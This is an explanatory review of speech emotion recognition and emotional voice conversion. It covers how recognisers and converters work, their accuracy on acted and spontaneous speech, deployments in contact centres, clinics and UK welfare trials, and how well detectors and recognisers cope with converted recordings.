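# Voice manipulation against speech emotion recognition, and how reliably it can be detected

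## What do voice emotion systems measure, and where are they used?

Speech emotion recognition software (a "recogniser") assigns an emotion label or score to speech, mainly from how the speech sounds. It might label a phone call "angry", or rate how agitated the speaker seems as 5 on a seven-point scale. Companies sell recognisers to contact centres, and researchers propose them for clinics, cars and classrooms. British benefit offices once tried a similar technology.

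Emotional voice conversion changes the emotion a recording seems to express but keeps the words and the speaker's identity. It can make a tired voice sound cheerful or a calm one distressed, so anyone who relies on an emotion recogniser has reason to ask whether a recording is what the speaker produced. Manipulation detectors score how likely a recording is to be synthetic or altered. Researchers call this field anti-spoofing or deepfake detection, and they call speech that has not been synthesised or converted "bona fide" or "genuine" speech.

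Most of the evidence on these technologies comes from academic systems, and much of it is based on actors reading set sentences. It is uncertain how well the findings apply to a worried person on a bad phone line, even for emotion recognition on recordings that no one has tampered with.

### From audio to a label

A recogniser receives audio as a long list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second of speech. It first converts them into features that describe the voice. In older designs, an engineer chooses these features: loudness, the rate at which the waveform crosses zero, and several summaries of how the energy spreads over low and high frequencies. Some of the models re-tested in *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) use 155 such feature values.

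Many current systems start with a speech encoder, a large neural network that has been trained on many recordings and converts each short moment of audio into several hundred numbers. Self-supervised encoders such as wav2vec2 and WavLM learned from unlabeled recordings by filling in masked stretches of audio. Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech, is also used as an encoder.

Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, describe the remaining steps using a deliberately simple system. It takes up to 15 seconds of speech and passes it through an encoder, either WavLM or Whisper. Each encoder layer produces its own representation of the clip, and with WavLM the system takes a weighted average of these. Three small convolutional layers then process each moment separately. The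 system averages the result over time, which reduces a clip of any length to one vector, and a two-layer classifier turns that vector into a probability for each emotion. The label is the emotion with the highest probability, so an operator who sees only "angry" cannot tell whether that emotion scored far above the others or only slightly.

Other recognisers give scores instead of labels, on three scales that psychologists use to describe emotion: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). Anger and fear, for instance, are both unpleasant and activated, and differ mostly in dominance. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, attached three small networks, one for each scale, to the same kind of encoder and mapped their outputs to a range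 from 1 to 7.

Both teams also ran a transcript through a text model and combined its output with the voice features. Adding the words helped, most of all with valence, where Lertpetchpun and colleagues saw agreement with human ratings rise from 0.70 to 0.73 (1 is perfect). Voice conversion does not change the words, so the transcript should still give a recogniser information that conversion has not altered. This is an inference from the design, since neither team tested converted speech.

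### Whose emotion the label records

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so its output can mean no more than those labels do. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the source of the labels in 35 collections of emotional speech. In 24 of the 28 acted collections, the label is only the emotion the actor set out to perform. In all seven collections from podcasts, television and other media, the label is the emotion listeners thought they heard.

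MSP-Podcast is a listener-labelled collection of English podcast clips. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes it as probably the largest speech emotion dataset. At least five crowd workers rate each clip from 1 to 7 for arousal, valence and dominance, and the final score for each attribute is the average rating. Each worker also picks one main emotion from nine options and, according to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), may add secondary ones such as "frustrated" or "concerned".

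Listeners often disagree about the emotion in a clip. If one of five hears a neutral voice, two hear anger and two hear sadness, there is no majority, and a system that needs a single label has to drop the clip. Feng and colleagues counted 15,932 training clips without agreement, about 19% of the training set, and trained on the full spread of votes to keep them. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures the spread in the newer release, MSP-Podcast 2.0, with normalised entropy, which is 0 when every vote goes to one emotion and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all of them. Between 20% and 34% of clips score above 0.6, depending on the portion of the data.

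In this procedure, nobody asks the speakers what they felt. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's practice, points out that researchers often present the task as finding a speaker's true emotion, although the labels record how third parties perceive it. Labels on acted speech are no better evidence of what the speaker feels, since an actor told to shout need not be angry.

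Suppose voice conversion makes a calm recording sound distressed, and both human listeners and the recogniser label it "distressed". The recogniser is right by the standard of its training labels, which reflect how speech sounds to listeners. The error occurs when a service treats the output as evidence about the speaker.

### Accuracy on acted and on spontaneous speech

Researchers often publish accuracies above 90% for acted speech, and much of that depends on how they divided their recordings. The popular acted collections have few speakers (four in SAVEE, ten in EMO-DB, 24 in RAVDESS), and each speaker performs every emotion. When recordings of one actor land in both the training and the test portion, a model can profit from having learned how that particular actor sounds when angry. Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained seven published model configurations twice, once with the speakers mixed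 and once with every test speaker held out. Across 21 pairs of model and collection, accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. A few of the pairs show the range:

| Model and collection | Accuracy, speakers mixed | Accuracy, new speakers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 encoder, EMO-DB | 96.8% | 89.9% | 14.3% |
| wav2vec2 encoder, RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| wav2vec2 encoder, SAVEE | 84.4% | 58.8% | 14.3% |
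| EmoFormer, EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional network, SAVEE | 88.1% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

The wav2vec2 model performed best, perhaps because its features vary less from one speaker to the next, though Baah-Mensah and Owusu say this explanation needs more testing. The results for SAVEE and the convolutional network deserve caution. SAVEE has so few speakers that holding one out leaves very little training data, and the two researchers had to guess some of the network's training settings because the original paper did not give them. Comparisons between papers were already unreliable. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites an earlier count in which 80.77% of papers that used IEMOCAP, the field's most popular collection of acted speech, had irreproducible results, mainly because there was no standard split between training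 and test data.

Emotion is harder to recognise in spontaneous speech. In 2025 the speech conference Interspeech hosted an open challenge using more than 324 hours of conversational speech from MSP-Podcast. The test set held 400 clips for each of eight emotions, so random guessing would score 12.5%. *MEDUSA* (2025), the winning entry, labelled 43.19% of the clips correctly and had a macro-F1 of 0.4316. Macro-F1 combines, for each emotion, the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the results over the eight emotions. Feng and colleagues combined three models, scored a macro-F1 above 0.41 and finished ahead of about 95% of the submissions. The top team in the preceding challenge had reached about 0.35.

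The field is improving, and 43% is far above chance, but the best entrant in an open competition still mislabelled more than half the clips. The organisers had left out every clip on which listeners failed to agree, and a live service receives those too. Accuracy also depends on the mix of emotions. The combined system of Feng and colleagues reached 57% on the development set, where neutral, happy and angry clips predominate.

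For the three scales the challenge used the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here x is the predicted scores and y the listeners' average ratings, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. The coefficient reaches 1 only when predictions and ratings match exactly, so a recogniser that ranks the clips perfectly but scores them all a point too high has a coefficient below 1. Lertpetchpun and colleagues won this part with 0.68 for arousal, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) single out the combination of audio and text models as effective in their summary of the whole challenge, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*.

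Acting does not explain the whole gap between 90% and 43%. *AffectDF* (2026) makes this point by comparing MSP-Podcast with ESD, a studio collection common in voice conversion research, whose English part has ten speakers reading the same 350 sentences in five emotions. The two collections also differ in recording conditions, in speakers, and in whether people read or talk freely. Their labels come from different sources too, so a comparison of "acted" and "spontaneous" speech reflects several differences at once.

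Zhang and colleagues tested how well two open general-purpose language models that accept audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, could name the emotion in speech without extra training. Both models, which have about seven billion parameters, scored below purpose-trained recognisers on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison. Rewording the prompt changed one model's macro-F1 by up to 49 points out of 100. The models did better at reproducing the spread of listeners' opinions. Larger commercial models may well perform differently.

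### Where services use them

Researchers often test voice emotion systems on recordings that have little to do with the uses they name. Wong and colleagues classified 88 papers by stated purpose and data. The most common purpose was to make voice assistants and other interactive systems respond better, yet none of the six most popular datasets came from that setting. Four of the six consist of acted speech, and 35% of the papers used no datasets outside the six. Sixteen papers named healthcare as a purpose, and 11 of those tested on almost entirely acted speech. The survey sampled papers mostly from speech conferences, so the exact shares could differ in another sample, but a modest difference would not remove the mismatch.

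**Contact centres and workplaces.** Valence AI, a San Francisco company, sells a model that analyses tone and pacing during live calls and sends an estimate of the caller's emotional state to voice agents, contact-centre software and sales staff. It also offers live coaching for the employees who take the calls, and quality checks afterwards. These uses come close to workplace monitoring, where European Union law largely bans emotion recognition. According to Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* (2026), the company reports 92% accuracy on internal benchmarks. The article compares this with a 2024 academic test on spontaneous voice messages, in which the best model reached 42.58%, but rightly cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. A buyer would need to know how many emotions the vendor's model had to distinguish, whether the speech was acted, and whether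 the test speakers were new to the model. Baah-Mensah and Owusu's results suggest that the last of these can change accuracy by tens of percentage points.

How the output is used matters as much as its accuracy. A contact centre that transfers callers labelled "frustrated" to a human risks little if the label is wrong. Biometric Update describes a possible next step, in which a bank or insurer uses emotion as one of the signals for deciding whether a call needs a fraud review. Karen Boyd and Nazanin Andalibi, whom Wong and colleagues cite, studied patent applications for workplace systems and found that many treat the output as the truth about a person's inner state and as suitable for informing decisions to hire, fire or call the police.

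**Clinical voice screening** looks for signs of illness rather than emotion. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested Kintsugi Voice, a program that looks for vocal signs of moderate to severe depression. They recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each participant answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more counts as moderate to severe. The team trained the model on data from 10,442 participants and evaluated it on the other 4,456.

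The tool flagged 71.3% of those at or above the cut-off (its sensitivity) and cleared 73.5% of those below it (its specificity). Both figures leave out 920 people, a fifth of the evaluation group, for whom the model returned "further evaluation recommended". Sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men. The results were checked against a self-report form, not a clinician's diagnosis, and three of the five authors work for the company and hold equity in it. Depression was also far more common in the sample than in the general population. Just over 45% of participants scored above 10, while the national rate of major depressive episodes is 8.6%. If 8.6% of the people screened had the condition and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about one positive result in five would be correct. The study tested volunteers at home, and Mazur and colleagues call for research on how the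 tool performs in clinics.

**Welfare.** From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paid for trials of Voice Risk Analysis, software that monitored phone calls with benefit claimants and beeped when it registered "high risk". It measured stress as a proxy for lying. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* explains the theory that arousal tightens the muscles, which makes them vibrate faster and raises the pitch of the voice. But an honest claimant who fears losing an income can be just as aroused as a dishonest one.

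The trials cost £2.16 million and drew on evidence from 45,000 calls, but only five of 23 pilots succeeded, according to the Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. Of 12 councils that used the software to review existing claims, one judged the trial a success. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), officials said they could not conclude that the software worked effectively and consistently, and had decided against using it.

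For *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010) interviewed staff and claimants in four of the areas. Staff liked the phone calls and the script, which sped up simple claims, but found the beeps unreliable because background noise could set them off and they sometimes seemed random. Most claimants did not know that software was analysing their voices. The councils had excluded elderly people and people with mental health problems from the trial, and the researchers could not recruit enough claimants whom the software had wrongly flagged, so the interviews underrepresent the people with most to complain about.

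### How to count a detector's errors

Personnel Today's *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* reports that, at a Nottingham jobcentre, only 37% of the people Voice Risk Analysis flagged as lying actually were. This figure doesn't show what share of honest callers were flagged or what share of dishonest callers were missed. Research on manipulation detectors measures these two kinds of error separately. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings flagged as altered, and the miss rate is the share of altered or synthetic recordings passed as genuine.

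Both depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Imagine a test with 1,000 genuine recordings and 200 altered ones, in which a higher score means "more likely altered":

| Line and threshold | Genuine recordings flagged | False-alarm rate | Altered recordings passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet line, 0.6 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 5% | 30 | 15% |
| Quiet line, 0.4 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
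| Noisy line, 0.4 | 250 | 25% | 8 | 4% |
| Noisy line, 0.6 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 10% |

On the quiet line, a threshold of 0.4 makes the two rates equal at 10%. This 10% is the equal error rate (EER), which most papers on detectors report; chance would give 50%. The EER gives little indication of how many false alarms a detector raises for each true one, and that number can be high when manipulation is rare.

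Now suppose a noisy line adds 0.2 to every score. A researcher who tests on the noisy recordings can raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 and will again report an EER of 10%. A running service, however, usually has a fixed threshold, set in advance. With the threshold still at 0.4, the service would flag a quarter of its genuine callers.

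## How does voice conversion change the emotion and keep the words?

The altered recordings that a detector has to find often begin as genuine speech that someone has put through conversion software. The software takes a recording x and a target emotion e and returns a new recording:

x′ = EVC(x, e)

Keeping the words and the speaker's identity intact in x′ is hard, because the features that carry emotion also help to carry both.

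### What carries emotion in a voice

Speech starts as a buzz from the vocal folds, which the throat, mouth and nose (the vocal tract) then filter. Dhar, Jana and Das (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion*, write this as X(ω) = G(ω)H(ω), where X is the speech, G is the buzz and H is the effect of the vocal tract at each frequency ω. How fast the vocal folds vibrate sets the pitch. Moving the tongue and lips changes the filter to produce different vowels, while the size and shape of the vocal tract help to make each speaker recognisable.

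Emotion affects how people speak, and researchers mostly study its effects on the level and movement of pitch, loudness, timing, and voice quality, such as how breathy or tense a voice sounds. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2021) explain in their review, *Emotional voice conversion*, that software for changing a speaker's identity can concentrate on the spectrum (how energy spreads over low and high frequencies) and keep the original pitch movement and timing. Software for changing emotion has to handle the spectrum as well as pitch, loudness and timing over whole phrases.

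All of these features also convey things other than emotion. A rising pitch can signal surprise, but it can also mark a question in English or distinguish two words in Mandarin. The spectrum that makes a voice sound harsh also distinguishes one vowel from another. The numerical "voiceprints" that software uses to compare speakers shift with emotion too, so Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Prefix*, checked the speaker identity of converted speech against an average of each speaker's voiceprints across five emotions.

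### A worked example with pitch

The simplest conversion changes only the pitch. It measures how far each short frame of speech lies from the speaker's usual pitch, in standard deviations, and moves the frame to the same relative position in the target emotion:

log f′ = μₜ + (σₜ / σₛ)(log f − μₛ)

Here f is the original pitch and f′ the new one, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log-pitch, and s and t stand for source and target. Equal steps in log-pitch correspond to equal ratios of pitch, which is roughly how people hear pitch.

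Suppose the source speech has a mean of 120 Hz and a log-spread of 0.10, and speech in the target emotion has a mean of 160 Hz and a log-spread of 0.20, with both means taken on the log scale. For a frame at 132 Hz:

- Distance from the source mean: log(132/120) = 0.095, or 0.95 standard deviations.
- The same distance in the target emotion: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
- New pitch: 160 × e^0.19 ≈ 194 Hz.

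The same formula raises a frame at 108 Hz to about 130 Hz. The gap between the two frames grows from 24 Hz to 64 Hz, so the voice sounds livelier as well as higher.

The formula alone isn't enough to change the emotion. It stretches the existing pitch curve but leaves its peaks where they were, even if an angry speaker would have stressed a different word. It also leaves loudness, rhythm and voice quality unchanged, and listeners need those cues to tell happy speech from angry speech because both can have a high, lively pitch. Some systems convert pitch with a formula of this kind and the spectrum with a neural network. Pitch and spectrum depend on each other in natural speech, so converting them separately can leave them mismatched.

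### Learning from unmatched recordings

Early systems learned from pairs of recordings in which one person said the same sentence in two emotions. Software lined up the two versions frame by frame, and a statistical model learned to turn one into the other. Such pairs are expensive to collect. Dhar and colleagues add that the most common statistical models smoothed away fine detail in the spectrum.

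Generative adversarial networks removed the need for pairs. One network, the generator, converts calm speech into angry speech, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the result from genuine angry speech. Each improves by competing with the other. But a generator could fool the discriminator with a convincingly angry sentence that has the wrong words, so a cycle-consistent network (CycleGAN) adds two further penalties:

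Loss = L_adv + λ₁‖B(A(x)) − x‖ + λ₂‖A(y) − y‖

L_adv is the penalty for failing to fool the discriminator. A converts calm speech x to angry speech and B converts it back, so the second term penalises any difference between x and the speech B returns. The third term penalises any change A makes to speech y that is already angry, which also helps to preserve the words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

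A CycleGAN handles one pair of emotions, so converting between any two of five emotions takes ten models. StarGAN uses a single generator that takes the target emotion as an input, and a classifier checks whether the output belongs to that emotion. Both types have usually worked frame by frame. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emotion Intensity and its Control for Emotional Voice Conversion* that such systems can't change how long the speech lasts.

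### Separating content from emotion

An autoencoder compresses speech into a code and learns to rebuild the speech from it. For emotion conversion, the decoder, which does the rebuilding, also receives a description of the emotion. If the code contains only the words and the speaker's identity, an operator can change the description from "neutral" to "excited" without changing anything else.

In practice, some of the original emotion leaks into the code. In *EmoCat*, Schnell, Huybrechts and colleagues at Amazon (2021) trained a separate classifier to predict the original emotion from the code alone, and it was right 64% of the time. Heavy leakage made the converted speech less intense, because the decoder could still pick up the neutral delivery of the original. Shrinking the code reduced the leak but badly damaged the sound.

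The team therefore trained the encoder to defeat an emotion classifier. Training normally passes back a gradient, which shows how to adjust a network to reduce its error. The standard method, gradient reversal, flips the sign of this gradient and scales it before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove whatever helped the classifier. A new classifier trained on the resulting codes chose the most common emotion 95% of the time, which suggests that most of the leaked information was gone.

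Schnell and colleagues noticed that this method corrects the encoder only weakly when a lot of emotion leaks through, because the classifier then does well and its error is small. They proposed giving the encoder −λΔ/‖Δ‖² instead, which makes small gradients large and large ones small. For disappointed speech, this raised listeners' ratings of emotional intensity by more than 20 points out of 100. For excited speech, they used a variant that only weakens large gradients, with mixed results.

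Words can also leak into the emotion representation. *Maestro-EVC* (2025) describes a system that extracts emotion moment by moment from a reference recording and aligns it with the new words. Its developers used the same adversarial approach to remove the reference's words from the emotion representation. Without that step, the output was less expressive and preserved the intended words less accurately.

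### Changing the timing

People speak faster or slower depending on their emotion. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) cites an earlier study that found speaking rate critical for transferring an emotional style. Sequence-to-sequence models can change the speaking rate because their output can be longer or shorter than the original. They generate a new series of frames and learn which part of the input to attend to at each step.

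This freedom introduces a new kind of error: the model can skip or repeat words if it fails to match its output to the right part of the input. Emovox, a system described by Zhou and colleagues in 2022, reduces this risk by learning from text as well as sound. During training, the decoder alternates between rebuilding speech from a representation of the written sentence and from a representation of the audio, and an added penalty keeps the two representations similar.

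### Copying a reference or following an instruction

Many newer systems are "zero-shot", meaning they can imitate a voice that was not in their training data from a short reference recording. They turn speech into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict new tokens much as a language model predicts words. *AffectDF* describes two such systems, GenVC and Vevo2, which it uses to produce test recordings. GenVC takes content tokens from the original recording, adds a summary of the reference speaker's voice and style, and generates new sound tokens from both. Vevo2 uses one set of tokens for prosody (melody and rhythm) and another for content and style, and handles the speaker's timbre in a later stage. Its developers trained it on about 101,000 hours of speech and 7,000 hours of singing.

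Yang and colleagues tested GenVC and VEVO, a system that also works in two stages. The first predicts tokens that carry timing and expression, and the second adds the acoustic detail of the speaker's voice. The team then built a version of VEVO that also gives the first stage an explicit description of the target emotion. In a test on acted speech, a recogniser judged whether each result had the intended emotion:

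| System | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Judged to have the target emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN variant | 5.9% | 0.57 | 36.8% |
| GenVC | 8.1% | 0.24 | 32.2% |
| VEVO | 10.1% | 0.48 | 47.5% |
| StepAudioEditX (audio-language model) | 4.4% | 0.43 | 21.9% |
| VEVO with explicit emotion control | 6.3% | 0.50 | 91.2% |

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. Researchers usually measure it by running transcription software on the converted speech. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two voiceprints, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

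The improved system reached 91.2% when the reference for both stages had the target emotion, 54.0% when only the first stage's did, and 33.0% when only the second stage's did. This fits the idea that emotion lies in both the timing and the spectrum.

However, the test conditions favoured the system. It had trained on other recordings of the same ten speakers, and its reference recordings were of the target speaker expressing the target emotion. Someone who wants to make a stranger sound distressed may not have a recording of that person in distress. The recogniser used to evaluate the results had also trained on these speakers, so the test doesn't show whether an independent recogniser would identify the new emotion.

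Audio-language models offer a different approach: a user supplies a recording and asks for the same words in another emotion. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked three open models to turn neutral acted speech happy, angry, sad or surprised. Two automatic judges, emotion2vec and the larger audio-language model Qwen3-Omni, assessed the emotion:

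| Model | Emotion matched (emotion2vec) | Emotion matched (Qwen3-Omni) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.1% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 25.1% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

The Kimi-Audio percentages are averages of its results for the four emotions, and they differ from the averages printed in the paper. Qwen3-Omni, as a judge, had five emotions to choose from, so random labels would have scored 20%. The models scored below that partly because much of their output still sounded neutral. Results also varied by judge. When Qwen2.5-Omni's target emotion was happy, emotion2vec labelled 45% of its output as happy, while Qwen3-Omni labelled only 10% as happy.

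An audio-language model can refuse the request, paraphrase the sentence or invent a new one, all in a clear and natural voice, whereas an older converter might garble a word. Zhao and colleagues counted word errors in the text that each model outputs alongside its audio, so their figures could miss words that were correct in the text but mispronounced in the audio. All three models have roughly seven to nine billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may follow such instructions better.

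### Making an emotion stronger or weaker

Turning mild irritation into rage takes more than extra volume, because intensity also shows in pitch and speaking rate. The 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues cites evidence that these cues can differ more between mild and strong versions of one emotion than between two different emotions. Most collections of emotional speech don't label intensity, so a model has few labeled examples to learn it from.

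Emovox assigns each training recording an intensity value without manual labels. It does this with relative attributes, a computer vision technique that compares examples by how strongly they show a property. A separate encoder passes the value to the decoder, and a user can choose a different value for the output. Zhou and colleagues report evidence from both automatic measures and listeners that this control works.

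Strong emotion is still difficult to produce. EmoCat converted neutral German speech by one woman into excited and disappointed speech, each at low, medium and high intensity. Its training data included more than 20 hours of her neutral speech but only 45 minutes of emotional speech, supplemented with over ten hours from an American speaker. Twenty-four German listeners rated the high setting as more intense than the low one, as intended, but in their ratings only low-intensity disappointment matched the real recordings. More intense versions also tended to have worse sound quality. Schnell and colleagues suspect that the decoder drifts towards an average of its training data, most of which was neutral.

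Zhao and colleagues tried to strengthen emotion in converted speech by amplifying a small group of neurons inside an audio-language model, those most active in successful conversions to a given emotion. With moderate amplification of Qwen2.5-Omni, 20 listeners preferred the amplified version in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%, but the word error rate rose from 19% to 30%. The strongest setting produced the largest gains in emotion but raised the word error rate to 204%, which is possible because added words count as errors. An automatic estimate of naturalness fell only from 4.00 to 3.91 out of 5, so the speech still sounded natural even though its words no longer matched the speaker's.

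### What listeners' ratings add

Automatic measures can miss what people hear, so researchers also ask listeners to score quality, usually from 1 to 5, or to choose between two versions. In a test by Yang and colleagues, ten listeners compared the improved VEVO with the original. They judged the improved version's emotion closer to a reference in 75% of trials and chose the original in 17.5%, while quality ratings were similar. This is good evidence of an improvement over VEVO, but the test didn't measure how often listeners would name the right emotion after hearing only the converted clip.

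Averages can also hide failures, because a system could produce the right emotion in only half of its clips and the right words in only the other half, yet have acceptable average scores for both. Zhao and colleagues avoided this when selecting examples for their neuron search by accepting a clip only if it had the target emotion and a word error rate of no more than 15%. Reporting the share of clips that pass a joint test of emotion, words and speaker identity would give a better idea of how often conversion works.

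### Spontaneous speech

*Natural Voices* (Du, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaturalVoices, a dataset meant to be more realistic than the acted studio speech of ESD. It contains 5,049 hours of podcast speech from more than 2,670 speakers, and draws on the same podcasts as MSP-Podcast but covers far more of them. Recognition software produced the transcripts and emotion labels, so the labels include its errors.

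Du and colleagues trained an existing emotion converter, DISSC, on 340 hours of this speech, balanced across four emotions, and tested it on podcast speech and on ESD:

| Measure | Podcast speech | Acted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 45.4% | 11.2% |
| Quality of original recordings (1–5) | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Quality after conversion (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.82 |
| Similarity to target emotion (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.05 |

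Although the converter had trained on podcasts, it damaged podcast speech much more than acted speech. Listeners thought the emotion came through better on podcasts, but the margins of error on those two ratings overlap. Some of the word errors may come from the two transcription programs used to count them, which nearly agreed on acted speech but gave word error rates of 50.7% and 40.2% on podcast speech. Even the lower rate means about two errors for every five words. The experiment covers only one converter, and newer systems might do better, but it gives good reason not to assume that results on ESD carry over to ordinary conversation.

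### Delay and live use

Live conversion has to work the first time and with little delay, whereas someone altering a stored recording can wait for the result and discard bad attempts. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured delay, so what follows about their systems is an inference from the designs.

A frame-by-frame converter can start producing sound soon after the speaker begins. The version of VEVO that Yang and colleagues built has to wait until the speaker has finished, because it bases each new token on the content of the whole utterance. If the target emotion makes speech last 10% longer, a live converter also falls six seconds behind for every minute of continuous talk, unless it can shorten the pauses.

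Audio-language models are moving towards live conversation. *AffectDF* describes Qwen2.5-Omni as able to generate speech in real time, and Kimi-Audio as having a low-latency component that turns tokens into sound as they arrive, but it doesn't report how long either takes to convert emotion. Companies already sell accent conversion for live calls. Changing a caller's emotion may take longer, since the software may need to process more of a sentence before it can place the stress.

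## Does converted speech change what an emotion recogniser reports?

Developers use emotion recognisers to grade their voice converters, and a converter scores well when the recogniser reports the intended emotion. The same result would worry a welfare service or contact centre that relies on a recogniser. Such a recogniser is normally trained only on genuine speech, so a fair test is to train one the same way, convert recordings it was not trained on, and compare its labels before and after conversion.

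Most papers report the share of converted clips that the recogniser gave the intended label. This measures success for someone who wants a calm recording to pass as distressed, but it can understate how often the recogniser stops reporting the original emotion. Someone who wants to hide distress needs only a label other than distress, and a clumsy conversion may be enough for that.

### EmoFake's recognition experiment

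For *EmoFake* (2022, revised 2024), Zhao, Yi and colleagues built a collection of converted speech for testing manipulation detectors. They ran seven open-source converters on ESD, a set of recordings of actors reading short sentences in English and Chinese. They checked the output with HGFM, a recogniser that processes speech frame by frame with a recurrent network, then adds statistics about the whole utterance. HGFM reported the intended emotion for 90.9% of the English conversions and 93.0% of the Chinese ones, compared with 98.1% and 99.5% of the actors' genuine recordings.

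Five of the seven converters worked only on sad speech, so their sad-to-neutral conversions are the collection's closest match to hidden distress. Each percentage here covers 700 clips from two speakers:

| Converter | Sad to neutral, English | Sad to neutral, Chinese | Sad to happy, English | Sad to happy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq-EVC | 98.3% | 54.0% | 98.9% | 59.1% |
| CycleGAN-EVC | 98.4% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
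| CycleTransGAN | 99.6% | 100% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| EmoCycleGAN | 97.4% | 99.7% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| StarGAN-EVC | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |

In English, HGFM labelled 97–100% of these sad-to-neutral clips as neutral. In Chinese, it labelled only 54% of the sequence-to-sequence system's 700 clips as neutral and gave the remaining 322 some other label. The published figures don't show how many of those 322 it still labelled sad.

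Because of how the experiment was designed, these numbers are not strong evidence that conversion fools recognisers. Zhao and colleagues trained four separate copies of HGFM: one on genuine English speech, one on converted English speech, and the same pair for Chinese. They then tested each copy on the clips it had trained on. The copy that scored 90.9% had trained on all 36,400 converted English clips, each labelled with the emotion it was supposed to express.

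A recogniser trained this way can do well without responding to emotion at all. It may memorise clips or pick up traces that a converter leaves in its output. A converter that uses a separate network for each pair of emotions could leave a slightly different trace for each target. The results for StarGAN-EVC make this a real possibility. HGFM gave the intended label to between 99.4% and 100% of StarGAN-EVC's English clips, depending on the target emotion, which is a higher rate than for the actors' own recordings. StarGAN-EVC may instead exaggerate emotion in a way that makes it easier to recognise, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

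The high scores therefore show only that a recogniser trained on converted speech can tell the converted emotions apart. A deployed recogniser has had no such training, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would label a sad-to-neutral clip neutral, sad or something else. The 7-point gap between genuine and converted English speech is also hard to interpret, because the two scores come from recognisers with different training data.

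The low scores are more informative. When CycleTransGAN was used to convert sad English speech to happy, a recogniser trained on those same clips labelled only 41.7% of them as happy. The clips probably contained little that the recogniser could use to identify them as happy, so the conversion seems to have failed.

### Recognisers trained only on genuine speech

Yang and colleagues ran a much better test when they evaluated their improved version of VEVO. Their main recogniser, a fine-tuned wav2vec2 model, had trained on four collections of acted speech, including ESD, but on no converted speech, and it was not used to train the converter. It labelled 92.6% of genuine ESD test clips correctly and gave the intended emotion to 91.2% of the converted ones. The team counted answers of "disgust" or "fear" as errors, since neither was ever correct in this test.

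The best converter in the comparison can produce the intended label almost as reliably as an actor can. The other four did far worse, so the result depends heavily on which converter is used.

The team repeated the test with emotion2vec, a widely used recogniser, which labelled 85.5% of the improved system's clips with the intended emotion, compared with 21% to 42% of the other systems' clips. This supports the main result, but emotion2vec is not fully independent of the converter, because the improved VEVO uses an emotion2vec model to summarise the emotion in its reference recording. When Yang and colleagues gave that model a reference with the original emotion and left the rest of the system unchanged, the share of clips that the wav2vec2 recogniser labelled with the intended emotion fell from 91.2% to 43.4%. A large part of the effect therefore comes from following the emotion2vec model's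 description of emotion, which also changes the wav2vec2 recogniser's output.

Emotion2vec may also have been trained on ESD. Yang and colleagues say that it was not fine-tuned on ESD, but *AffectDF* says that emotion2vec+, the family that includes the converter's emotion model, was fine-tuned on several collections, including ESD and MSP-Podcast. If the version used for scoring was also fine-tuned on these collections, both recognisers in the test had learned from the same actors as the converter.

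This overlap matters because if a converter and a recogniser have both learned how the same ten actors sound when angry, the recogniser is likely to label the converter's angry speech as angry. It may do so less often for an unfamiliar speaker. A service's recogniser might miss the new emotion in a converted recording, or it might be so uncertain about the original that even a weak conversion changes the label.

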